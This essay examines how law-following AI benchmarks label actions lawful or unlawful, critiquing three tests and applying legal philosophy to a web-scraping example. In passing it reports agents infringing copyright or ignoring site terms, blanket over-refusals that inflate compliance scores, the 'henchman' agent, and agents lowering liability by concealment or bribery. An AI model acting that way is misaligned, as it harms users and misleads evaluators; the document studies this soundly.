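# Labelling actions as lawful or unlawful when lawyers and judges disagree

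## Tests of law-following AI and the labels they depend on

Researchers test whether an artificial intelligence system obeys the law by putting it in situations where it could break the law and recording what it does. To score the result, they need to know whether the action in each situation was lawful. They decide this beforehand and record the answer as a legality label, usually one of two words or a 0 or a 1.

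Whether an action is lawful is not always clear. Two judges may decide the same case differently, higher courts overturn lower ones, and lawyers can give opposite advice on the same clause. Some legal questions have no single right answer. A test with hundreds of labels can still produce a score with a decimal place, but the score does not show how many of those labels a competent lawyer would dispute.

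The demand for such labels comes largely from a proposal about AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use software tools, for instance to browse or edit files, as well as writing text. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that developers should design these agents to obey a broad set of human laws, above all where an agent exercises government power. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which loyally serves its principal (the person it works for) and treats breaking the law as one drawback to weigh among others. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an agent must follow, and they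 would let it take some actions that it thinks may turn out to be illegal.

Suing after an AI agent has broken the law works badly against governments, whose officials often enjoy immunity. *Law-Following AI* therefore proposes that, in some high-stakes settings, agents be evaluated before deployment and permitted only if they reach a minimum score. It also suggests milder measures. Private developers might have to disclose how reliably their agents follow the law, and government agents might refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate of its performance on law-following benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). All of these proposals require measuring how well agents follow the law, and somebody has to label the cases used in that measurement.

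O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer law to ethics as a standard for AI partly because law has recognised sources and procedures for resolving disputes about its meaning. That advantage is smaller in a test, because courts settle disputed points when someone brings a case, but whoever writes the test needs the answer before any court has looked at the facts.

More than forty scholars, mostly from law and computer science, discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, repeat that the policy needs a way to determine whether an agent follows the law well enough. They also list what to look for in a benchmark: whether its inputs resemble real situations, how subjective its right answers are, whether those answers stay right over time, whether the test might leak into training data,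 and whether developers can game it. Answers to legal questions are often subjective, and they often change over time.

Many laws require a particular state of mind, such as intent, so a description of what an agent did may not be enough to determine whether it broke the law. The workshop proceedings raise this difficulty, which other kinds of AI test seldom face. Most participants favoured inferring an AI system's state of mind from whatever best explains its behaviour, though many doubted that such systems have states of mind at all.

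### Items, rates and agreement

An item is a single test case. It specifies the facts, the action, the jurisdiction and the date, because laws differ between countries and change over time. For example, an item might describe an agent in the United States that, in February 2026, downloads the front page of an online shop whose terms of service forbid automated access. The labeller, which may be a person or another model, gives the item a label of either "lawful" or "unlawful".

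The violation rate is the share of test items in which an agent acted unlawfully according to the labels. An agent that acts unlawfully in 30 of 100 items has a violation rate of 30%. Some researchers instead report the share of items without a violation, called the legality rate or compliance rate, which would be 70% for this agent. An agent can get a perfect score by refusing every request, so a good test also counts over-refusals, which are refusals to perform lawful actions.

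To find out whether labels depend on who supplied them, researchers have a second labeller go through the same items. The plain percentage of matching answers exaggerates the agreement, because two people who mostly give the same answer will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions of "lawful" and "unlawful". A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

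Suppose two lawyers label 100 items. Both answer "unlawful" on 70 and "lawful" on 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each lawyer answering "unlawful" on ten of them. They agree on 80 items, so pₒ is 0.80. Each lawyer answered "unlawful" 80 times, so by chance they would both answer "unlawful" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and "lawful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes pₑ 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each lawyer had answered "unlawful" on half the items, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

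A high kappa is evidence that two labellers apply the same standard, but not that the standard is correct, since two people who have learned the same wrong rule can agree perfectly.

### Three ways of arriving at a label

Three tests published in 2025 and 2026 obtained their labels in quite different ways, so the labels reflect different amounts of legal judgement.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) needed the least legal judgement, because each photograph's label depends only on its source. Of its 200 images, 100 come from the US National Park Service and are in the public domain as government works, and 100 come from DepositPhotos, a commercial stock library that sells licences. The agent receives a commercial job, such as picking the main picture for a hiking website, a print for T-shirts and caps, or a cover for an investor presentation. The researchers used software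 to match each public-domain image with a commercial one of similar content and quality, and human annotators removed pairs that looked unequal or showed a watermark. The agent therefore has to open a file's metadata to learn whether the image is in the public domain. A suitable public-domain image is always available, so the agent can finish the job without infringing copyright.

Even these labels rest on two assumptions. The first is that fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected works, does not apply. Hui and colleagues consider only commercial settings in which they think the defence implausible. The second is that the user holds no licence, which the prompts do not state. They tell the agent that the pictures are in a folder, and the neutral version does not mention rights. In some of the runs that ended in a violation, the agent had seen the copyright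 notice and reasoned that a user who supplies images for a project has presumably cleared them. Hui and colleagues class this reasoning as a mistake. It is probably a bad policy for agents, but a human designer who found stock photographs in a client's project folder might well think the same, and the label is right only if the user in fact has no licence.

For *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) had to interpret documents to label websites by whether they explicitly prohibit scraping, the automated collection of a site's content. Site owners state their wishes about scraping in their terms of service, which are a contract with users, and in robots.txt, a small file that lists what automated visitors should not fetch. The researchers started with the 3,000 most visited sites in February 2026 and removed adult sites, sites mainly in languages other than English and sites unreachable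 from the United States. Their final sample has 1,895 sites. They labelled a site "explicitly prohibited" if either document forbids scraping (1,626 sites) and "not explicitly prohibited" otherwise (269 sites). A short program read the robots.txt files by fixed rules, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, read the terms of service.

The instructions to GPT-5.2 include many legal judgments. They require the model to answer "prohibited" when a site's terms ban copying or distributing content, even if the terms don't mention scraping, on the grounds that scraping involves copying. The model must give the same answer when the terms allow scraping only with written consent or only by search engines. These rules are sensible, but they stretch the meaning of "explicitly". The robots.txt rule is also broad. If a file blocks a single named AI crawler, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, the site counts as off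 limits to every agent in the test, although all of them identified themselves to websites under another name.

The most important labelling rule is that a site counts as prohibited if either its terms or its robots.txt forbids scraping. On 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, or 63%, the terms forbid scraping but robots.txt contains no general block. Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations and found that the agent had stated a reason in 535. In almost 70% of those, the agent had read robots.txt, seen no restriction and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had read the terms as permitting scraping. The researchers attribute both patterns to failures of legal interpretation, and many of the cases must be. But where the terms ban only copying, an agent that finds no rule against scraping in them has departed from a labelling instruction, though perhaps not from the law. Whether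 scraping against a site owner's wishes is unlawful is a separate question, and Imperial and colleagues expressly decline to claim that any action in their study was a legal violation.

The labels in *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) involve the most legal judgement. The researchers wrote 60 requests, ten in each of six fields of European Union law: data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. A language model then reworded each request nine times, for a total of 600. Every request sounds innocent, and whether the agent carries it out lawfully depends on the settings it picks when it calls a software tool. A rubric citing EU legislation lists the settings that count as illegal, and a trial is labelled illegal if the agent picks any of them.

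Only the data protection requests are public. In them, the agent works for a car insurer and handles dashcam footage from accidents. One request is for a summary of a video, "including the relevant audio events". Under the rubric, an agent that switches on voice detection to comply has breached Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But Article 6 makes processing lawful on any one of six grounds, including consent, necessity for a contract with the person concerned, and the company's legitimate interests. An insurer studying footage that its own customer sent in with a claim could at least argue the last two. Lichkovski and colleagues concede in an appendix that the regulation contains such justifications, but they left them out and describe the outcome as a preliminary measure of an agent's leaning towards "potentially illegal behavior".

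The rubric also varies little with the facts. Eight of the ten public requests carry an identical list of forbidden settings. Face detection is left off the list where a woman has consented to the processing of her facial data, and location history where a client wants his own records. But every prohibition stays in place in another request, where the policyholders have consented to the sale of their data to a partner company. That may be right, since Article 6 ties consent to specific purposes, but another data protection lawyer could reasonably disagree. The competition items raise similar doubts. Lichkovski and colleagues treat frequent tracking of a direct competitor's prices as algorithmic collusion, but the main EU rule on collusion concerns agreements and concerted practices between firms, and one supermarket watching another's prices does not obviously involve either.

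### What the agents and the people did

In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest legality rate of the seven models on EU-Agent-Bench, at 55.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B had the lowest, at 38.1%, a gap of 17.2 points (the text of the paper gives 27.4, which does not match its own results). Model size made no consistent difference, and the smallest of the three Qwen models scored higher than the other two. Adding the relevant legislation to Gemini's instructions hardly changed its score. Lichkovski and colleagues tested no human participants.

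The test also excluded every trial in which a model did not call the tool that the request needed, which left only about 30% of trials in the most affected category. This rule would exclude an agent that declined on legal grounds as well as one that malfunctioned, so the test does not measure over-refusal or give agents credit for caution.

Hui and colleagues tested eleven models, current at the end of 2025, on several versions of each request. The table gives violation rates for the website job. The last column is for requests in which the user is in a hurry and tells the agent not to worry about copyright.

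| | Neutral request | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without legal training | 35.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 38.3% | 10.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 40.4% | 12.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout (Meta) | 49.6% | 24.2% | 64.6% |

Half of the images in the pool are restricted, so an agent that ignored copyright would violate it 50% of the time. Llama-4-Scout did no better than that on the neutral request, and the better models' violation rates were not much lower. Hui and colleagues read 100 violations and found that in about 45% of them the agent had never opened the metadata. The models could do better when reminded of copyright. Even an instruction to forget about copyright lowered the violation rate of the commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, possibly because it brought the subject up, but it raised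 the rate of the freely downloadable models, including Llama-4-Scout.

The human figures are somewhat uncertain because the groups were small. Hui and colleagues recruited 176 people for twelve combinations of job and instruction, or roughly fifteen for each. The 0.0% in the table means that none of about fifteen people chose a restricted image.

On ScrapeBench, five of the six agents scraped nearly all of the prohibited sites when simply asked to. The exception, xAI's Grok, declined to scrape 11% of them. Compliance rose steeply when the prompt included both documents and a warning about legal liability, reaching 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 13.8% for Qwen3 Max. When the user told the agents to ignore the site's terms, Claude refused on 99.7% of the prohibited sites and 98.5% of the others. Imperial and colleagues found blanket refusals in its replies, with no reasoning about the particular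 site. Someone looking only at the compliance rate would have thought Claude almost perfectly obedient.

Their human baseline has a milder form of the same problem. They asked 180 Americans to decide, site by site, whether to press a "scrape" button. With the bare request, people declined to scrape 48.9% of prohibited sites, far more than any agent, and 38.9% of permitted ones. With the legal warning, the figures rose to 65.1% and 45.8%. People did tell the two kinds of site apart, but not by much, and a large part of their compliance looks like general wariness.

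The researchers recruited lay people for both groups and observed what they did, but did not ask them to label the action as lawful or unlawful. The baselines are useful for judging whether agents behave worse than the people they might replace, but they do not affect how reliable the labels are.

### Who checked the labels, and which cases are missing

Of the three teams, only Imperial and colleagues report checking their legal labels. They labelled a random 15% of the sites, about 284, by hand and compared the results. Agreement was 97.9% for terms of service and 98.9% for robots.txt, with a kappa of 0.91. Because about 86% of the sites in the sample are prohibited, two labellers who each answered "prohibited" 86% of the time would agree on about 76% of sites by chance. Correcting for this, 97.9% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.91.

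That figure is high, corresponding to disagreement about the terms of perhaps six sites. But it measures agreement between GPT-5.2 and the people who wrote its instructions, with both using the same criteria, so it shows that the model followed the scheme faithfully. Two of the paper's three authors are legal professionals who helped to design the labelling, but the paper doesn't compare labels from lawyers who worked separately, or test the labels against those of a lawyer who had no part in the scheme. The researchers also ran the check after removing the sites most likely to cause disagreement.

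The annotators for Copyright-Bench looked for watermarks and compared the quality of the pictures. The image's source had already settled the legal question, so Hui and colleagues report no legal review of individual labels. A second opinion would have been most useful for EU-Agent-Bench, but Lichkovski and colleagues name no reviewer of the rubric and record no disagreement about it. They keep five of the six categories private so that the items do not end up in training data, a normal precaution that also prevents outside lawyers from checking those labels.

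All three tests could use two-way labels mainly because of how the researchers chose the cases. Imperial and colleagues dropped every site that allows scraping on conditions, such as attribution or non-commercial or educational use, to keep the labels clear-cut. They do not report how many sites this removed. Hui and colleagues left out fair use and every licence with conditions. Lichkovski and colleagues kept situations that lawyers might argue about but removed the justifications on which the argument would depend.

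The first two choices have a good defence. If an agent does the forbidden thing in a clear case, one on which competent lawyers would nearly all agree, the fault lies with the agent. In a contested case, where competent lawyers reasonably differ, the same result might reflect only a different view of the law, and the researcher could not tell whether it did. Clear cases are therefore the right test of whether agents respect plain prohibitions. The defence is weaker for EU-Agent-Bench, because removing a justification from the rubric does not remove it from the facts the agent sees. The benchmark's violation rates run from 45% to 62%, but the agent may have acted lawfully in some of the trials counted as violations.

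The violation rates apply only to the cases selected for each test. A rate of 38% on Copyright-Bench does not mean that an agent infringes in 38% of its commercial picture choices. An equally careless agent would have had a much lower rate if the pool had contained 20 restricted images instead of 100. The ScrapeBench rates also do not cover sites that permit some uses and forbid others, where an agent has to work out which kind of use its user intends.

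These omissions matter because O'Keefe and his co-authors, whose proposal prompted such tests, want agents that can reason about ordinary legal language, accept a tolerable amount of legal risk and consult a lawyer when the question is hard. An agent could score perfectly on Copyright-Bench by reading one line of metadata, and on ScrapeBench by applying a short list of rules to two documents. Test designers can keep contested cases in, for instance by using finer answer scales, but they then need labels for questions on which the labellers disagree.

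## What a legality label claims

If one lawyer labels an item "lawful" and another labels it "unlawful", they may disagree about the law. They may also have answered different questions, one about what the statute requires and the other about what a judge would do. The results of a test that records only the labels don't show which of these happened.

A labeller who writes "unlawful" could mean any of four things: that the law, correctly understood, forbids the action; that a court would rule against it; that competent lawyers agree it is illegal; or that the words of some rule cover it. For most actions, the label is the same whichever meaning is used. Shooting a shopkeeper to rob the till, for example, is unlawful in all four senses. In contested cases, an action can be unlawful in one sense but not in another, and legal philosophers have argued over each of the four.

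### The legally correct answer

Most people who see the word "unlawful" take it as a statement about the law that is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. In a contested case, it can be such a statement only if the law contains an answer even though lawyers disagree about what it is. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that the law nearly always does, a view known as the right-answer thesis. He defended it in a series of essays and in *Law's Empire* (1986).

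One of Dworkin's examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, citing the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argues from such cases that when the plain rules don't settle a question or would lead to an absurd result, judges still argue about what the law requires, and they appeal to principles. Because these principles bind judges, he counts them as part of the law. On his account, the correct view of the law follows from whichever set of principles best fits and justifies the existing statutes and decisions. A mature legal system contains so many statutes and decisions that two rival sets of principles will almost never fit and justify them equally well. One party is therefore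 nearly always entitled to win, even if nobody can prove which.

The main opposing view comes from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Legislators use general words and cannot foresee every situation, and they have not decided what they would want in the ones they missed. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car. Whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor is unclear, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle it. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. He thought that when a case falls outside the settled core of a rule, the judge has to choose, and so makes a little new law.

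American appeal judges considered an example in 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose software shops on Amazon for its users. One judge said that the computer-access statute, enacted in 1986, was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Another said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Hart would say that the 1986 Congress had not settled the question. Dworkin would tell the judges to find and follow the principles behind the statute.

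The disagreement is about whether those principles are more definite than the rules. Solum (1987) points out in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* that Dworkin ties the meaning of a legal text to its justification, so any uncertainty about the justification makes the law uncertain too. This is the most serious difficulty for the right-answer thesis. If one judge thinks that the computer-access statute protects owners' control of their machines and another thinks that it punishes digital burglary, telling both to find the statute's best justification will not make them agree.

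Solum was arguing against the critical legal studies movement, some of whose members claimed that a judge can reconcile any result with the law. He answered with easy cases, such as a homeowner eating ice cream in her own kitchen, who breaks no law on any reading. Ken Kress argued similarly in 1989 that easy cases are too common for the law to be radically indeterminate. Solum called the law determinate when only one result is consistent with the legal materials, indeterminate when every imaginable result is, and underdeterminate when the law excludes some results but leaves several. He thought that even the hardest cases were underdeterminate.

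A form that offers only two answers has no place for underdeterminate cases, in which the law rules out some outcomes but leaves more than one open. For example, a judge can choose among many orders, and the law may rule out most of them. A labeller who thinks that both "lawful" and "unlawful" are defensible cannot record that the law excludes many other outcomes, so a heavily regulated question looks the same on the form as one that no law addresses.

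Brian Leiter, another philosopher of law, separated two complaints that critics often confuse. One is that legal reasons fail to justify a single result, and the other is that they fail to explain why judges decide as they do. A judge may vote out of political conviction for the result that the law requires, so evidence that politics influences judges does not by itself show that a legal question has no answer.

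Most legal scholars now accept that the law sometimes runs out, leaving a case with no legal answer. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends the contrary view without relying on Dworkin's claim that moral principles are part of the law. He begins with judges who were disciplined for deciding close cases by tossing a coin. If the law gave no answer in those cases, it is hard to see what legal duty the judges broke. The philosopher Joseph Raz had suggested that such a judge breaches a professional duty to choose the morally best outcome. Capps replies that a duty binding on judges as judges is itself law, so the law had not run out.

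He then argues that default rules fill the remaining gaps. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If nothing else decides a case, the party with the burden of persuasion loses. For example, a town might ban yellow houses and prosecute someone whose house is on the border between yellow and orange. On the usual account of vagueness, it is neither true nor false that the house is yellow, so the town has not proved its case and the owner wins.

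This is a good answer to how a judge should decide a lawsuit, but it is less helpful to a labeller. "The town failed to show a violation" does not obviously mean the same as "painting the house that colour was lawful". A labeller who treats them as the same will label every truly open question "lawful", and the test designer should disclose this. Capps also concedes that recognising a perfectly balanced case is no easier than seeing which side a close one favours. He thinks judges can only make their best estimate, as a cook does when cutting two tablespoons from a stick of butter. On his account, two careful judges may reach opposite results in good faith, though at most one is right.

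A label in this sense can therefore be false even if the whole panel supports it. Nobody can look up the true answer, so the labellers' opinions are only evidence about it.

### What a court would decide

In "The Path of the Law" (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defined legal duty in a way that is easier to check. He observed that people pay lawyers because courts can take their money or their freedom. He then imagined a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to avoid those consequences. A statement of his legal duty is useful to this man only as a warning of what judges will do to him. Holmes concluded that a legal duty is simply a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for certain conduct.

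If a label forecasts how a court would rule, it can be tested against the result when a court decides a similar case, which may eventually happen. American federal judges make similar forecasts when they apply state law on a point that the state's courts have not settled, and try to predict how its highest court would rule. *Law-Following AI* considers the same method for AI agents. An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, whereas a forecasting agent would be guided by the expected ruling of a human institution with authority to settle disputes.

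Hart objected that the prediction theory leaves no room for a court to be wrong. He compared judges to the official scorer in a game, whose ruling is final but who is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can misapply it. If the rule were "the score is whatever the scorer says", the players would be playing a different game. The theory is also useless to judges. It implies that a judge on the highest court who wants to know the law could find it by forecasting her own vote, an implication that Leiter called "manifestly silly", as Capps notes.

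A test designer could accept all this and still use forecasts to guide action under uncertainty. O'Keefe and his co-authors allow for that, but they point out a problem particular to agents. An agent could lower its predicted liability by hiding evidence from the court, bribing a judge, intimidating a juror, lying under oath or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Each of these changes what a court is likely to do without making the original action more lawful. A test that rewarded low predicted liability would therefore reward skill at concealment.

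If a label forecasts a court's ruling, the instruction can specify an honest court that knows all the facts. This excludes rulings that result from bribery or hidden files, but it also moves the question back towards the legally correct answer. If the court must also have no political bias and make no legal mistakes, forecasting its ruling is the same as deciding what the law requires. A usable instruction has to idealise the court less than that, for example by specifying a typical panel of a named appeal court ruling on the facts in the item.

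Forecasting rulings also doesn't work where no court is ever likely to hear the case. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of rules that bind the executive branch but that nobody can ask a court to enforce, including some that its authors most want government agents to obey.

### What competent lawyers agree on

A third approach makes the profession itself the standard. Law is a practice, and people learn from other practitioners which arguments count. Hart held that plain cases are plain because there is general agreement about how the words apply. Solum uses a similar idea, taken from Wittgenstein, to answer sceptics who say that anyone can interpret any rule to permit anything. A signpost carries no instructions for reading it, but a traveller who walks in the direction of its blunt end has still made a mistake, because people who use signposts share a way of reading them. Similarly, a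 lawyer can always invent an argument that eating ice cream at home is illegal, but no court or colleague would accept it. If shared practice makes a legal statement correct or incorrect, near-unanimity among competent lawyers settles the label.

Researchers can measure professional agreement by asking a panel, but a whole profession can be mistaken about the law. From 1984, American lawyers learned that courts must defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* as contrary to a 1946 statute. If professional agreement determined the law, lawyers who had always opposed the doctrine would have been wrong until the Court ruled their way. Dworkin raised this kind of objection. A lawyer can argue without contradicting herself that her colleagues have misunderstood a rule. She may be mistaken,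 but the number of lawyers who disagree with her doesn't prove it.

In the same decision, the Supreme Court justices disagreed even about whether contested legal questions always have answers. Capps reports that the majority thought every statute has "a single, best meaning", while Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question.

Lawyers are also least likely to agree on the items where a test most needs their agreement. If a designer defines "unlawful" as "competent lawyers agree that it is illegal", an item on which those lawyers split has no label. The designer also has to say separately who counts as competent. If the designer chose lawyers because they gave the accepted answers, their agreement would not be evidence for those answers.

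### What the words of a rule forbid

In the last and narrowest meaning, the labeller asks whether the action falls within the words of a statute, contract or policy. Frederick Schauer gave the fullest defence of reading rules this way in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Rules use a general class of things, such as vehicles, as a rough proxy for what serves or defeats a purpose, such as quiet in the park. They save people from arguing about the purpose every time and let strangers predict one another's behaviour. These benefits depend on people following the words even when the purpose calls for a different result, because someone who follows a rule only when it serves its purpose is following the purpose and not the rule.

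Lon Fuller raised the main objection in 1958, in reply to Hart. He asked whether the ban on vehicles would stop veterans from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but few people would call the memorial illegal. The literal reading is even more absurd in Capps's example, an ordinance that bars "cats, dogs and other animals" from a public museum. Human beings are animals, but readers know that the council did not mean to exclude visitors, because they consider what a sensible speaker would be trying to say. Lawyers do the same, and they also apply rules about which text prevails when two conflict.

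Schauer's argument shows why officials might do well to stick to the words of a law, but it does not show that the words are the whole of the law. Still, literal labels take little effort to produce and are repeatable, and the existing tests of agents rely heavily on them. They are sound as long as the designer reports them as findings about a text, because "the terms of service forbid this" is a much weaker claim than "this is unlawful".

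### Four ways for a case to be hard

Labellers often mark an item as "hard" or "unclear", but these words are as ambiguous as "unlawful". They can mean that the law has no answer, that it has an answer nobody can find out, that one lawyer struggles with a question others find simple, or that the profession is divided.

Capps distinguishes some of these using three instructions to choose a number. A person told to pick any number from one to twenty has no correct answer to find. If she is told to guess which number a random-number generator has picked, there is a correct answer, but she cannot work it out. If she is told to give the number of squares that a full team of chess pieces occupies, she may have to stop and think, but the answer is sixteen. Kress drew the same distinction in legal terms, between doubt about whether the law settles a question and doubt about whether anyone can know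 how the law settles it.

How hard a lawyer finds a legal question is a poor guide to whether other lawyers disagree about it. In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a Michigan school district's agreement to protect some minority teachers from layoffs ahead of white colleagues with longer service. The Court struck down the arrangement by five votes to four, with Justice Lewis Powell writing the lead opinion and Justice John Paul Stevens dissenting.

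A test designer who had asked only Powell would have recorded "unlawful", and one who had asked only Stevens would have recorded "lawful". Neither man's answer, however confident, could have shown that the Court was split. A labeller's doubt can also mislead, since a junior lawyer may hesitate, only because she lacks experience, over a question that every specialist would answer the same way. A designer therefore needs to know at least two things about each item: how sure each labeller is and how far the labellers agree. Neither establishes whether the law contains an answer, because a panel may split evenly when the law is open or when half of its members are mistaken.

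### One item under four meanings

The four meanings can produce different labels for the web-scraping item from the previous section, in which an agent downloads the front page of an online shop whose terms forbid it. The law depends on facts the item leaves out. In this example, the shop is in California, anyone can view the page without logging in, the terms are behind a link at the bottom of the page, and the shop has never told the user to stop.

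The first legal question is whether a contract exists. Terms of service bind people who agree to them, and American courts generally look for notice of the terms and some sign of assent. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California, held that a link to the terms on every page was not enough to bind a customer who had no other notice of them. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), it declined to hold a customer to terms even though the sign-up screens had told her that continuing meant accepting them. By contrast, in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeal court in New York bound a company that had queried a database every day and knew the terms.

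Under these cases, an agent that never looks at the terms probably does not bind its user to a contract, but one that opens them and then downloads the page may have given its user the knowledge that makes the terms binding. It is unsettled whether courts will treat what an agent has read as something its user knows.

Even a valid contract may not cover the action. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta and for Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, holding that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit collecting public pages while logged out. A few months later another judge in the same district dismissed a similar suit by X, formerly Twitter, partly because X's contract claims would have given it control over public posts, in conflict with federal copyright law.

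The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who uses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second phrase narrowly, so that it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them but not people who use permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract or policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

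In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), LinkedIn wanted to stop hiQ from collecting public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit thought that the phrase "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open. Many people took this to mean that scraping public data is legal. Later that year, however, the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, though he left some of hiQ's defences open, and the parties settled with a judgment against hiQ. The same scraping was probably allowed under the statute but forbidden under the contract.

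The newest ruling directly concerns AI agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant logs into customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on an earlier decision that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. The Ninth Circuit overturned her order on 4 August. The appeal judges regarded the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who "accesses" the site (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They supported this reading with the rule of lenity, one of the default rules that Capps describes, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability. In September the court left the ruling in place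 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The judges ruled narrowly, leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws and noting in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that a software provider that helps its users enough will at some point become the responsible party, but says nobody can yet tell where that point is. A label that reads "the agent acted unlawfully" fits poorly with the ruling, because the statute applies to people and the court did not count the agent as one. The label makes sense only if it refers to what the user did through the agent, or to what a human would have done in the agent's place.

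Two of the main authorities for labelling this item, *hiQ* and the Amazon decision, were also rulings on preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders made before trial. Judges at that stage assess who is likely to win, so both rulings are themselves forecasts.

The table applies the four meanings to the item and to a variant in which the user has an account and ticked a box accepting the terms. The answers are reasoned interpretations of these cases, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

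| Meaning of "unlawful" | Link at the bottom of the page | User ticked "I agree" |
|---|---|---|
| The legally correct answer | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful, as a breach of contract |
| What a court would decide | Lawful | Lawful if the chance of a lawsuit counts; otherwise probably unlawful |
| What competent lawyers agree on | Probably no agreement | Probably agreement that the terms bind, less on whether copyright law overrides them |
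| What the words of the terms forbid | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The label in the first column changes from "lawful" to "unlawful" when the labeller asks about the terms instead of the law. In the second column, the forecast depends on whether the labeller should assume that the shop has sued, which most instructions don't specify. Without that assumption, the labeller should answer "nothing", because no shop would sue over a single page and the computer-access statute requires a loss of at least $5,000 for most private claims. A labeller told to assume a lawsuit may well answer that the user breached the contract. Holmes would have seen little difference here, since he thought that a duty to keep a contract meant only that one must pay damages for breaking it. Other lawyers hesitate to call a mere breach of contract "unlawful", so the instructions should specify whether it counts.

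ScrapeBench uses the literal meaning, and Imperial and colleagues stayed close to it for the prohibited sites but were less careful with the sites whose documents contain no prohibition. They acknowledge in a footnote that silence in the terms does not establish that scraping is presumptively lawful, though it reduces or removes the risk of a breach of contract. Copyright or privacy law might still forbid a particular act of scraping. Yet they count every refusal on those sites as an over-refusal, and their abstract describes agents as refusing "despite it being lawful". Assuming that scraping is lawful is probably harmless for the single front page in their task, but the over-refusal figure measures how often agents decline when the site has not objected.

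### When a court later changes its mind

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database he was entitled to use. A jury convicted him under the computer-access statute, and the regional appeal court upheld the conviction, following its own precedent. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly and reversed the decision by six votes to three. Congress had not changed the relevant words in the meantime.

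Suppose a test contained an item with those facts, set in Georgia in 2019, and a lawyer had labelled it "unlawful". Anyone who thinks the statute always had a correct meaning, which the Supreme Court found, should say the label was wrong from the start. William Blackstone took this view in the eighteenth century, writing that an overruled decision was never law, rather than bad law. Sachs (2019), in *Finding Law*, defends a modern version for unwritten law, arguing that people routinely identify and apply social norms that nobody deliberately made, and that judges can do the same. Anyone who follows Hart, and thinks the statute's words left the question open, should say the Court made a choice in 2021 that changed the law.

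The label was correct as a forecast of what courts in Georgia would do in 2019, and the later ruling does not change that. It was wrong even then if it was meant to report professional agreement, because appeal courts elsewhere in the country had already read the statute narrowly.

American law sometimes treats an overruling as a statement of what the law always was, and sometimes as a change in the law. When the Supreme Court announces a new reading of federal law and applies it to the parties before it, other courts must apply that reading to earlier events in civil cases that are still open. But if a court unexpectedly widens a criminal statute, it may not apply the wider reading to earlier conduct, because people had no fair warning. An amendment by the legislature normally applies only to later conduct, so labels for earlier conduct remain correct.

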